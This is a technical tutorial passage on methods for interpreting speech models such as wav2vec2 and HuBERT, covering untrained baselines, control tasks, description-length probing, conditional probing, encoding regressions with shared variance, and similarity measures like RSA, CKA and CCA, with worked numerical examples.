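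Chrupała and colleagues used probes and representational similarity analysis (RSA) on the layers of each model, before and after training, leaving out only the transformer's two convolutional layers, whose output was too large. For pairs of frames, they used RSA to correlate the similarity of the frames' vectors with whether the frames had the same phoneme label. For whole utterances, they pooled the frame vectors with either a plain average or a weighted average with learned weights. They then correlated the similarity of the pooled vectors with the similarity of the phoneme transcriptions. To calculate transcription similarity, they divided the number of edits needed to turn one transcription into the other by the length of the longer one, then subtracted the result from 1. For example, "cat" and "cap" differ in one of three phonemes, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

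| Analysis | Difference between trained and untrained transformer | Difference between trained and untrained recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on frames | Large | Small |
| RSA on frames | Small | Small |
| Probe on utterances | Large | Large |
| RSA on utterances | Large | Large |

If Chrupała and colleagues had used only frame-level probes, they would have concluded that training had only a weak effect on how the recurrent networks encode phonemes. But the utterance-level scores of the trained and untrained networks differed, starting at the first recurrent layers.

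Chrupała and colleagues explain the difference by how information moves through the two architectures. In an untrained recurrent network, each vector mixes the current frame's features with those of the previous time step. This gives a linear probe new combinations of features and some local context, which both help it recognise phonemes, and the benefit grows over several layers. In an untrained transformer, each vector combines information from every time step, starting in the first layer. With random weights the result is close to noise, and deeper layers don't improve it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the connections. Training tasks and data can't account for the contrast, since neither network was trained, but the transformer did receive different acoustic features as input.

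The difference at utterance level is large partly because averaging weakens the baseline. Chrupała and colleagues found that averaging an untrained recurrent network's activations over time gives values around zero, which leaves the probe with little information. A frame-level probe that finds phonemes in an untrained network isn't wrong, even though they treat sensitivity to training as a desirable property of an analysis method. The phonemes are decodable there, and the mistake would be to attribute that to training.

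Chrupała and colleagues recommend running every analysis on a randomly initialised model as well, using more than one method, and including utterance-level analyses alongside frame-level ones. They found that learned pooling gave more erratic results than a plain average. Unlike wav2vec2, none of the three models they studied takes the raw sound wave as input, so researchers have to measure how well an untrained wav2vec2 does rather than infer it from these results.

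### How many untrained models to use

One untrained model may score unusually high or low by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses many untrained models. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity apparently predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

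In the proposed test, a researcher gives the same architecture new random weights *B* times and trains a probe on each version. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of untrained models that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

If four of 100 untrained models match or beat the trained one, p = 5/101, or just under 0.05. With *B* untrained models, the smallest possible p is 1/(*B* + 1). The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so a researcher who applies it to tests of 12 layers needs p ≤ 0.05/12 = 1/240, which requires at least 239 untrained models. The researcher doesn't have to pretrain these models but does have to train a probe on every layer of each one.

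*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to BERT, a text model, using 100 untrained versions for comparison. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained model, but no layer did significantly better than the untrained versions. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the untrained versions significantly. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is available from the identity of the words.

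The calculation applies unchanged to speech models, but the results for BERT do not. Random weights can preserve the differences between a text model's tokens, but a spoken word sounds different every time. An untrained speech model may therefore be a strong baseline for the speaker's voice or loudness, but a weaker one for word identity. The p-value accounts only for variation among random weights, so if all the scores come from the same three test speakers, a low p-value doesn't show that the difference would hold for other speakers.

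### Control tasks

Untrained models show what the architecture contributes, and control tasks estimate how much a probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned a random part of speech to every word in a text corpus, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" always as an adjective. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label, so it can't learn them for words missing from its training data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

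Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a recurrent language model. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the control task's random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The larger probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the control task, so its high accuracy on real parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the probe still reached 97.2% on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, did not consistently improve selectivity.

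Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 on the first to 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the part of speech. If so, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better.

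This interpretation depends on what control-task accuracy measures. If it reflected only the probe's ability to memorise, the same probe should do equally well on any representation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* with the language model GPT-2 and an untrained version of it. They used a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and a prompting method that trains vectors placed before the text so that the model itself produces the label.

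| Method | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real task, untrained GPT-2 | Control task, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |

Control-task accuracy fell for every method when Li and colleagues replaced the trained model with the untrained one, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. The two kinds of control also give conflicting results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it memorises the most, but it learns the least from an untrained model.

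Hewitt and Liang's results show the dependence in the other direction. Their linear probe reached 75.7% control-task accuracy on an untrained recurrent network that used ELMo's trained word vectors, higher than on either trained layer. Li and colleagues reset the word vectors as well, which may explain why their control-task accuracy fell. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing similar probes on the same representation. Differences in selectivity between layers or models may show only where word identity is easier to read.

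Researchers have to construct a control task differently for speech, because a frame has no entry in a fixed vocabulary. Giving each phone a different random label doesn't work, because the control task is then just the real task with the names changed. They could instead use forced alignment to find the words and give each word a random phone label that all its frames share. A probe would then have to recognise the word across different voices and pronunciations, which is harder than recognising a written word. A low score could mean that the probe memorises little or that the layer doesn't identify words well, and running the control on an untrained model would only partly separate these possibilities. Random labels for speakers are a simpler check on leakage. A probe can learn them if the same speakers appear in training and testing, but it should do no better than chance on new speakers.

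Large probes can also memorise when trained on speech models, but Hewitt and Liang's numbers do not apply there. A hidden layer of 10 units was enough to probe ELMo for parts of speech. It may be too small to probe wav2vec2 for phones, because the probe has to handle variation between voices.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that accounts for how hard a probe has to work as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that one person has the representations and their labels, and that a second person has only the representations. The description length is the number of bits that the first person needs to send so that the second can recover all the labels. If both have the same trained probe, the cost is

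−Σ log₂ *p*(correct label | representation)

A label takes 0 bits to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 1, and 2 bits if the probe gives it a probability of 1/4. The second person doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total number of bits also has to cover the probe.

The online code does this by sending the labels in blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 frames and 32 possible phones. The first 100 labels take log₂ 32 = 5 bits each, or 500 bits. Both people then train the same probe on those 100 frames and use it to encode the next 300 labels. If these take 2 bits each, they add 600 bits. A probe trained on all 400 frames then encodes the last 600 labels at 1 bit each, for a total of 1,700 bits. With a different representation, the probe might learn more slowly and need 4 bits per label in the second block but still 1 bit in the third. The final probe would be just as good, but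 the total would be 2,300 bits. The online code is therefore shorter for representations from which a probe can learn a property with few examples.

The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. Its length is

KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ *p*(correct label | representation)]

where α is a distribution over the weights that both people agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and E is an average over weights drawn from β. The first term measures how far the weights have to move from the starting assumption, so a simple rule costs less to send than a complicated one.

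Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the online code was also longer for the random labels (302 kilobits compared with 173). They then tried ten combinations of probe depth and size. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, although the real labels had the shorter description length in all ten.

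The score can also show differences between trained and untrained models that accuracy understates. A part-of-speech probe on ELMo's first layer above the word vectors reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained model and 95.7% when that layer and the one above it had random weights. The online code took 192 kilobits with the trained model and 294 with the random weights, or 53% more.

The two codes usually gave similar results, but they disagreed about whether ELMo's second layer helps decide if two expressions refer to the same thing. The online code was shorter for the trained model than for the random one (55 compared with 65 kilobits), but the variational code was shorter for the random model (54.3 compared with 56.8). Description length grows with the number of examples and depends on the set of labels, so a researcher can't compare the length for phones with the length for speakers. Description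 length doesn't replace an untrained baseline, because a property that is easy to hear in the audio may have a short code in any network.

Both codes work with speech, but the online code divides the data into blocks, which need the same care as any other split. If frames from one recording fall into several blocks, the probe will encode the labels of later frames after training on near copies of those frames, and the total code length will be too low. Keeping all of a speaker's recordings in one block avoids this.

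### Probes and measures that need no training

Measures that compare distances directly can seem safer than probing because they have no probe that could memorise anything. De Heer Kloots and colleagues compared the two approaches by testing whether a model trained on Dutch represents Dutch better than other models do. They pretrained a wav2vec2 model on 831 hours of Dutch and compared it with three models of the same architecture: one trained on 960 hours of English, one on 100,000 hours in 23 languages (including 4,500 hours of Dutch), and one on 600 hours of non-speech sounds.

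The ABX test was one measure that needed no training. It takes two examples of the same phone, A and X, and one of a different phone, B, and counts how often A is more similar to X than to B. Chance is 50%. De Heer Kloots and colleagues also measured how tightly the examples of each phone cluster after principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variation, and after linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the phone labels to find the directions that best separate the phones.

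The probe and the LDA clusters showed a clear advantage for the Dutch model on Dutch phones, but the advantage was less clear in the ABX test and the PCA clusters. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that the information specific to Dutch may occupy a small part of the model's representation space. A probe can find a few informative directions among 768 dimensions, but a distance over all of them mostly reflects whatever varies most. In their ABX test, A, B and X also came from different speakers, so differences between voices may have hidden small differences between phones. Measures with and without training both showed the advantage for whole words.

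They also fine-tuned the models to transcribe Dutch. On read speech, the word error rate was 10.4% for the Dutch model, 12.7% for the multilingual model, 21.5% for the English model and 43.5% for the non-speech model. These results support the probing evidence that training on Dutch helped, although the Dutch model also had an advantage because some of its pretraining data came from the same corpus as the test data. The error rates don't show that the recognisers use the information found by probing.

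An earlier study used distances of this kind and found that the training language had little influence on how wav2vec2 distinguishes native from foreign sounds. The Dutch results suggest that such a finding may come from an insensitive measure, so researchers should train a probe before they conclude that a model has learned nothing specific to its language.

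## Separating one feature from others that vary with it

A probe for grammatical category may succeed by recognising words. "Table" is usually a noun and "the" is a determiner, so a probe that can identify the spoken word will get most categories right, even if the speech model has learned nothing about grammar. Scoring higher on the trained model than on a randomly initialised one doesn't rule this out, because training may have taught the model only to recognise words.

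Many features of speech vary together. Long sentences tend to have more complicated structures, and a word largely determines its phonemes. Neuroscientists also have to separate such features when they relate speech to brain recordings. In *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech*, features that describe how speakers articulate phonemes helped to predict brain activity, but the useful information was the timing of the phonemes, not the details of their articulation. Simple acoustic features also explained why a decoder could distinguish groups of phonemes from the recordings.

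### Comparing a representation with a bag of words

In *Wave to Syntax*, Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether speech models encode syntax, the structure that groups words into phrases and sentences. They averaged the frame vectors of each utterance and trained two probes on the averages. One predicted the depth of the sentence's syntax tree, which is the number of nested levels of phrases. The other, a trainable version of RSA, used the speech model's vectors to measure each sentence's similarity to 200 reference sentences, and learned to predict from these how similar the sentences' syntax trees were. Shen and colleagues removed the words from the trees, so two sentences with the same structure counted as similar even if they shared no words.

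That step removes the words from the answers but not from the speech model's vectors. Words such as "because" and "which" often introduce a subordinate clause, so a probe could estimate tree depth from vocabulary alone. Shen and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on a bag of words, a vector that records which words an utterance contains but not their order. For tree depth, they also trained probes on the number of words alone.

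The speech models encoded syntax most strongly in their middle layers. For tree depth, those layers outperformed the bag of words once Shen and colleagues appended the word count to the vectors. They concluded from the comparison that most of the syntactic information in speech models is entangled with information about words. BERT, a text model they included as an upper reference, encoded syntax more strongly and consistently. An earlier study had found most linguistic features to be stronger in speech models than in BERT. Shen and colleagues consider that implausible and suspect that the study scored its probes on the same data used to train them.

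If a layer scores higher than the bag of words, its score can't come only from information about which words occurred, at least in a form that a linear probe can use. A lower score is harder to interpret. The bag of words comes from a correct transcript, but a speech model identifies words imperfectly. A layer could therefore score lower because it has less information about which words occurred, even if it contains information about word order that the bag of words lacks.

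### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with this problem by giving the probe the baseline as well as the representation. If B is the baseline, such as the identity of the word, and R is the representation, the two approaches calculate

usual comparison = performance(R) − performance(B)

conditional probing = performance([B; R]) − performance([B; 0])

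The square brackets join two vectors end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros that keeps the input the same size. The representation no longer has to supply information that the baseline already contains.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 words in a text can belong to only one grammatical category, and the other 100 are ambiguous words such as "run". A probe given only the word classifies all 900 correctly and half of the ambiguous ones, for an accuracy of 95%. Suppose also that a layer encodes the category of only the ambiguous words. A probe on that layer classifies all 100 of them correctly and a quarter of the others by chance, for an accuracy of 32.5%. The usual comparison subtracts the first accuracy from the second and gives −62.5 percentage points, which suggests that the layer is useless. Conditional probing instead compares the word-only probe with one that can combine the word and the layer.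 The combined probe classifies every word correctly, so the difference is +5 points.

Hewitt and colleagues measured performance by the average of log₂ *p*(correct label), so their results are in bits. They used conditional probing to test Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that ELMo's first layer seems better than its second for predicting parts of speech because words are easier to identify there. With ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline, the usual comparison gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so word identity explained about half the gap between the layers. For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role (such as subject or object), the gap shrank less, from 0.18 to 0.13 bits.

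In RoBERTa, a text model with 12 layers above its word vectors, the usual comparison suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the word vectors fades, while the rest persists into deeper layers. Using conditional probing didn't change the results for names or sentiment, so a confound that matters for one property may be harmless for another.

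A researcher could apply the method to speech by using forced alignment to find the word at each frame and appending that word's identity to the frame's vector. If the combination does better than the word's identity alone, the layer supplies additional information. That information might still not be grammatical. It could be the word's duration or its position in the sentence, unless the baseline includes those too.

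The baseline also has to describe words well. Researchers often represent vocabulary with fastText vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers for words, computed from written text. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen and colleagues found that a linear classifier predicted parts of speech from fastText vectors with only 62.8% accuracy. With such a baseline, a layer could improve the score simply by identifying words better than the vectors do.

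### Subtracting phonemes before probing for words

Conversely, a probe that seems to detect words may be detecting their phonemes. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tested this on the base versions of HuBERT and wav2vec2. To remove phoneme information before probing, they fitted a regression that predicts each frame's vector from its phoneme label, then subtracted the prediction from the real vector. This is roughly the same as subtracting each phoneme's average vector from every frame of that phoneme.

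To test whether the subtraction had worked, they trained a linear probe to predict phonemes from what was left. Always guessing the most common phoneme would be right 11.6% of the time.

| Vectors given to the phoneme probe | HuBERT, layer 9 | wav2vec2, layer 7 | wav2vec2, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 84% | 74% |
| Phonemes subtracted, dimensions first rescaled to equal variance | 28% | 27% | 51% |
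| Phonemes subtracted without rescaling | 58% | 58% | 99% |

Without rescaling, the probe did better on layer 12 after the phonemes had supposedly been removed. Huo and Dunbar suggest that the spread of the vectors still differed between phonemes and that the probe used that difference. The subtraction may instead have added information, because it uses the correct phoneme labels. If the estimate for *s* is slightly wrong, every frame of *s* shifts by the same amount, and a probe can learn to recognise the shift. Under either explanation, researchers who remove a feature need to test whether it is gone. Some of the remaining accuracy arose because Huo and Dunbar left single-phoneme words out of the regression to avoid removing words along with phonemes. When they included those words, phoneme accuracy fell below 16% in layers 1 to 10 of both models.

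They then probed for words. With the original vectors, accuracy peaked at a little over 90% in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec2. Subtracting single phonemes left the overall pattern unchanged. Subtracting triphones (a phoneme with the ones before and after it) lowered accuracy substantially for words of three to six phonemes. But in those same layers, accuracy remained well above 50.3%, the score for always guessing the most common word that contains the triphone. Short sequences of phonemes therefore can't fully explain how the probe identified words.

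Sequences of more than three phonemes might explain the result. Huo and Dunbar didn't subtract them because the regression would have had too few examples of each, and they acknowledge that the models may combine sounds over longer stretches without representing words as such. The result also depends on keeping all frames of a spoken word in the same cross-validation fold, so that the probe can't match test frames to near copies in the training data.

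A task without a word probe gives some evidence that the subtraction leaves useful information. Huo and Dunbar used HuBERT's ninth layer to divide speech into word-like pieces and group those that seemed to be the same word. They scored each group by the average edit distance between its members' phoneme transcriptions, where 0 means identical. With settings from earlier work, subtracting phonemes improved the score from 0.508 to 0.463, while subtracting triphones worsened it to 0.556. The improvement required correct phoneme labels, which people trying to discover words in an unfamiliar language usually don't have.

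### Controlling for several features with an encoding probe

An encoding probe can include several confounds at once, whereas conditional probing and subtraction usually handle one at a time. Leaving out one feature set and measuring the rise in unexplained variance (UV) shows what that set adds to the others. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen and colleagues sampled about 230,000 non-silent frames from 100 hours of LibriSpeech, at most 15 per utterance. They fitted the regression on 80% of the data and calculated UV on the other 20%. They represented each frame's word with a fastText vector, and their syntactic features included the word's part of speech and its depth in the sentence's syntax tree.

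They used ridge regression, which chooses the weights **W** and constants **b** that minimise

Σ‖**h** − **Wf** − **b**‖² + α‖**W**‖²

where **h** is a frame's vector and **f** is its list of features. If two features are almost interchangeable, ordinary regression can give one a huge positive weight and the other a huge negative one. The second term penalises large weights and so makes the fit more stable. Shen and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty, α, by cross-validation and chose it again each time they left out a feature set.

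In the base version of wav2vec2, the best decoding scores for speakers and phones came from different layers. Speaker accuracy was 94.5% in layer 12 and 45.7% in layer 6, while phone accuracy was 46.3% in layer 12 and 69.8% in layer 6. The encoding probe gave more consistent results, with acoustic features contributing more than speaker labels in every layer, including layer 12.

In the wav2vec2 model that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned to identify speakers, phonetic and acoustic features contributed almost nothing from about layer 7 upwards, even though a probe could still decode phones in the top layers. The dominance of speaker identity may be specific to this model, because they fine-tuned it on the same 100 hours of speech that they used for probing, so it was trained to separate exactly those voices. A publicly available wav2vec2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to identify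 speakers in a different corpus looked much like the base model.

The encoding probe can show what syntactic features add when the regression already includes a fastText vector for each word. In BERT and in the base and speech-recognition versions of wav2vec2, leaving out the syntactic features raised UV, but leaving out the fastText vectors raised it more. Both contributions were largest in BERT and smallest in base wav2vec2. These results are compatible with *Wave to Syntax*. Most but not all of the syntactic information may overlap with information about words.

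It is less certain how much of that smaller part is grammar. The syntactic features included parts of speech, which fastText vectors predict poorly, so the syntax set may have supplied information about words that the vectors lacked. It also included the word's position in the utterance and the total number of words. A model could encode either for reasons that have little to do with grammar, such as tracking how close a frame is to the end of the recording.

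### Variance that features share

Leaving out one feature set at a time can underestimate the importance of both. Suppose that a researcher fits an encoding probe with feature sets A and B and several others, and gets these invented results:

| Features in the regression | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| All except A | 0.52 |
| All except B | 0.55 |
| All except A and B | 0.70 |

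Leaving out A raises UV by 0.02, leaving out B raises it by 0.05, and leaving out both raises it by 0.20. The difference, 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.13, is variance that either set can explain. When the researcher removes only one set, the other still explains this shared variance, so adding the two single-removal effects gives 0.07, which understates what A and B explain together. If A and B were exact copies, removing either one alone would not change UV.

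The regression doesn't show how to divide the shared 0.13 between A and B. A accounts for 0.02 of the variance if none of the shared portion is assigned to it, and 0.15 if all of it is. The range for B is 0.05 to 0.18. Researchers should report the smaller figure to show whether the layer contains information that only A describes, and the larger to show how much A could explain without B.

Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, give the general formulas for two feature sets:

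unique(A) = R²(A and B) − R²(B)

shared(A, B) = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B)

One study compared speech models with simpler features to find out why the models are good at predicting brain activity. Nine patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain had listened to a 30-minute podcast excerpt, and the researchers predicted the recordings from layers of Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM and from simpler features such as spectrograms, phonemes and word meanings. In early layers, the simpler features could account for nearly all the variance that the speech models explained. The part unique to the speech models grew in later layers. Measuring only how well each layer predicted brain activity would not have separated these two parts.

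Feature sets can share much of the variance they explain. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* (2021), a brain study, fitted one model with all five of its feature sets and five more that each left out one set, to measure each set's unique contribution. It then subtracted the five unique contributions from the total variance explained. The remainder, which more than one set could explain, was larger than the unique contribution of any single set.

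The shared part can also be negative. For example, one dimension of a layer might record how far the speaker's pitch is above or below that speaker's own average. If pitch varies as much between speakers as within each speaker's speech, pitch alone explains half of the dimension's variance and the speaker's label alone explains none. Together they explain all of it, because the label supplies the average to subtract. The shared part is then 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. A negative value means that the two features explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone.

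Shen and colleagues also left out feature sets in pairs, which supplies the fourth number in a calculation like the one above. A complete account of five feature sets requires 2⁵ − 1 = 31 regressions, one for each combination, and leaves 31 separate parts of the variance to interpret. According to *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech* (2022), the approach quickly becomes intractable as the number of sets grows. Leaving out only pairs chosen for a reason, such as syntax and vocabulary, is more manageable.

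### What the size and form of the features change

To test how much the size of a feature set matters, Shen and colleagues used PCA to compress the fastText vectors, which had 100 dimensions compared with 25 for the acoustic measurements. Vocabulary's measured contribution to wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original size with 25 dimensions and about 29% with 10. They therefore have more confidence in comparisons of one feature set across models than in rankings of different sets within a model. For example, the finding that vocabulary contributes more to BERT than to wav2vec2 is safer than the finding that vocabulary contributes more than syntax.

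Leaving out a set also gives the regression fewer columns, which alone could affect UV. To check, Shen and colleagues kept all the columns but shuffled one set across frames, so that each frame received another frame's values. The results closely matched those from leaving the set out, so the rise in UV came from losing the features' information, not from having fewer columns.

How a feature is encoded also affects how much it appears to explain. Shen and colleagues described each frame by a list of phone probabilities, such as 0.7 for *s* and 0.2 for *z*. When they replaced the list with a single label for the most probable phone, the phonetic features explained less of the representation. A researcher who used only labels would underestimate how much the model's vectors depend on sounds that fall between two categories.

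Ridge regression usually applies the same penalty to every feature set, which may suit a small set but not a large one. Shimizu and colleagues used banded ridge regression, which chooses a separate penalty, α, for each set. This can make comparisons between sets of different sizes fairer, but it can't add information that a set lacks.

The regression is also linear, so it adds up the effects of the features. It fits one average shift for each speaker and one for each phone. If a speaker pronounces *r* unusually but other sounds normally, the regression can't capture that pattern, because it depends on the combination of speaker and phone. This variation counts as unexplained even though the features describe the speaker and the phone correctly.

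Features left out of the regression can distort its results too. If each speaker used a different microphone, the speaker label would identify the microphone as well, and the regression would attribute any effect of the microphone to the speaker. Shen and colleagues also describe their probe as observational, which means it can't show whether a model uses a feature.

### Non-speech sounds and neighbouring words

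Another way to handle correlated features is to design the data and comparisons so that the correlation can't produce the result. De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, a study of when models learn different aspects of language. They trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch: two wav2vec2 models, two HuBERT models from the first round of training, and two from the second. They analysed each model every 1,000 training steps, up to 100,000.

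The analysis used recordings of a single speaker, so differences between voices couldn't affect the results. For grammatical categories, it measured how well nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs form separate clusters, testing this on words that weren't in the data used to find the clusters. An analysis can't pass that test from a memorized list of words and their categories, but it could still rely on something else that words in a category have in common, such as a typical length or ending.

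For sentence structure, the researchers used a structural probe, which works with a dependency parse. The parse links each word in a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. The probe learns a linear projection in which the distance between two word vectors approximates the number of links between the words. The researchers then reconstructed the links from these distances and counted how many were correct.

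Reconstructing many of the links between words doesn't require much grammar, because words often depend on their neighbours. In "the old dog slept", the correct links are the–dog, old–dog and dog–slept. A rule that joins each word to the next gets two of the three right, missing only the–dog. Neighbouring words may well have similar vectors in a speech model, since each frame's vector mixes in information from the surrounding audio.

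De Heer Kloots and colleagues compared each reconstructed parse with both the correct parse and a chain that links neighbouring words. They also ran the analyses on a wav2vec2 model that other researchers had trained on 900 hours of non-speech sounds. The parses reconstructed from the speech-trained models eventually matched the correct parse better than the chain, while those from the non-speech model matched the chain better. Proximity in time can therefore produce a parse that looks partly correct, but it doesn't explain the result for the speech-trained models.

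Comparison with the non-speech model also changed when learning appeared to start. Scores for most kinds of linguistic structure began to rise at the start of training, but in the wav2vec2 model that the researchers describe in detail, most did not exceed the non-speech model's scores until about 10,000 steps. Grammatical categories took about 25,000 steps and sentence structure about 50,000. Without the comparison, a researcher could have mistaken the early rise in the syntactic scores for the start of learning syntax. After 100,000 steps, the sixth layer of the first-round HuBERT model still scored no higher than the non-speech model on either syntactic measure, although other layers scored higher.

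These controls leave some explanations open. The non-speech comparison shows that training on environmental sounds isn't enough, but not that the model needs Dutch in particular, because De Heer Kloots and colleagues didn't include a model trained on another language. The only non-speech model was a wav2vec2 model, so differences from HuBERT may partly reflect the training method. The structural probe may also use word identity. If it learns that "the" usually depends on a noun soon after it, it can correctly place a link that the neighbour rule misses, even if the model doesn't represent the structure of the whole sentence.

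In wav2vec2 and first-round HuBERT, acoustic information reached its maximum first, followed by phones, syllables and words, and then by syntax. Syntax is more abstract than sound but also depends on longer stretches of speech, so this order alone doesn't show which difference makes it emerge late. De Heer Kloots and colleagues note that the models may take longer to combine information across words. A model may also have to distinguish words before it can represent the relations between them. The researchers propose testing this second explanation by suppressing information about word forms during training and checking whether syntax still emerges.

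## Comparing representations across layers, models and languages

A probe tests for one property at a time. Similarity measures address broader questions, such as whether two layers organise speech in the same way, or whether a layer places vowels close together when they sound alike. Researchers can't compare two models' vectors number by number, because the twelfth number in one has no counterpart in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), centred kernel alignment (CKA), canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and Procrustes distance avoid this problem. These measures can give different answers, and even a single measure can do so when a researcher changes which sounds to compare, which layer to report or which other model to use as a baseline.

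### RSA on four vowels

As a formula, the RSA score for two spaces, X and Y, is

RSA(X, Y) = ρ(distances among the items in X, distances among the same items in Y)

Here ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. *N* items give *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer arranges vowels by their sound. A vowel's sound depends largely on its first two formants, the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. The first varies with the height of the tongue and the second with how far forward it is. In this invented example, the formants are (3, 14) for the vowel in "beat", (5, 12) for "bet", (7, 9) for "father" and (3, 7) for "boot". The units are Bark, a scale that approximates how listeners perceive frequency.

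| Pair of vowels | Distance between formants | Rank | Distance in the layer | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beat–bet | 2.83 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| bet–father | 3.61 | 2 | 0.18 | 3 |
| father–boot | 4.47 | 3 | 0.14 | 2 |
| bet–boot | 5.39 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| beat–father | 6.40 | 5 | 0.33 | 6 |
| beat–boot | 7.00 | 6 | 0.29 | 5 |

Four pairs differ in rank by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4:

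ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89

If the researcher leaves out "boot", the remaining three distances have the same order in both spaces, and ρ rises to 1. If they leave out "bet", two of the three distances swap ranks between the spaces, and ρ falls to 0.5. These changes come from the condition set, the items RSA measures distances between, because the layer stays the same.

### What each measure ignores

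RSA with Spearman's correlation ignores how much larger one distance is than another. With cosine distance, it also ignores the length of the vectors.

CKA compares inner products instead of distances. The researcher subtracts the average vector in each space, then calculates the inner product of every pair of items. If *K*ᵢⱼ is the inner product of items *i* and *j* in the first space and *L*ᵢⱼ is their inner product in the second,

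CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

The score ranges from 0 to 1. It doesn't change if someone rotates a space or multiplies all its vectors by the same number.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) first finds the pair of directions, one in each space, that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of all the correlations, regardless of how much variance each direction accounts for. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original representation.

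Procrustes distance is the sum of squared differences that remains after rotating one space to fit the other as closely as possible. If the researcher first centres both spaces and scales them to a total size of 1, the distance ranges from 0 to 2 and, like CKA, does not change with rotation or overall scale.

This invented example shows how far the scores can diverge. Two layers each have two uncorrelated dimensions, with variances of 10 and 1. The layers share one dimension, and their other dimensions are unrelated.

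| Dimension in common | CCA (average) | CKA | 1 − Procrustes distance / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of 10 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Variance of 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

CCA gives the same score whether two layers share their largest source of variation or their smallest. CKA almost ignores the smallest source because it squares the variances, while Procrustes distance gives it more weight.

Which behaviour is better depends on whether the low-variance directions contain noise or the phone information that a researcher is looking for. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) recounts earlier experiments on identical networks trained from different random starting points. CKA correctly matched their corresponding layers, while CCA and its variants did not. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) instead tested the measures on models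 that were known to behave differently. Procrustes distance did consistently well, but CKA was insensitive to moderate differences.

All these measures depend only on the representations, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves for RSA and a variant of CCA. Two layers with a similarity of 1 can therefore lead to different outputs if the weights after them differ.

### High scores from unrelated data

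A CKA of 0.8 sounds high, but unrelated data can produce it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a study of language models, explains why. When vectors have many more dimensions than there are items, random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so each item is similar only to itself. That is true in both spaces, and CKA counts it as agreement. If each space contains *n* vectors of *d* independent random numbers, CKA comes out at about

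*d* / (*n* + *d*)

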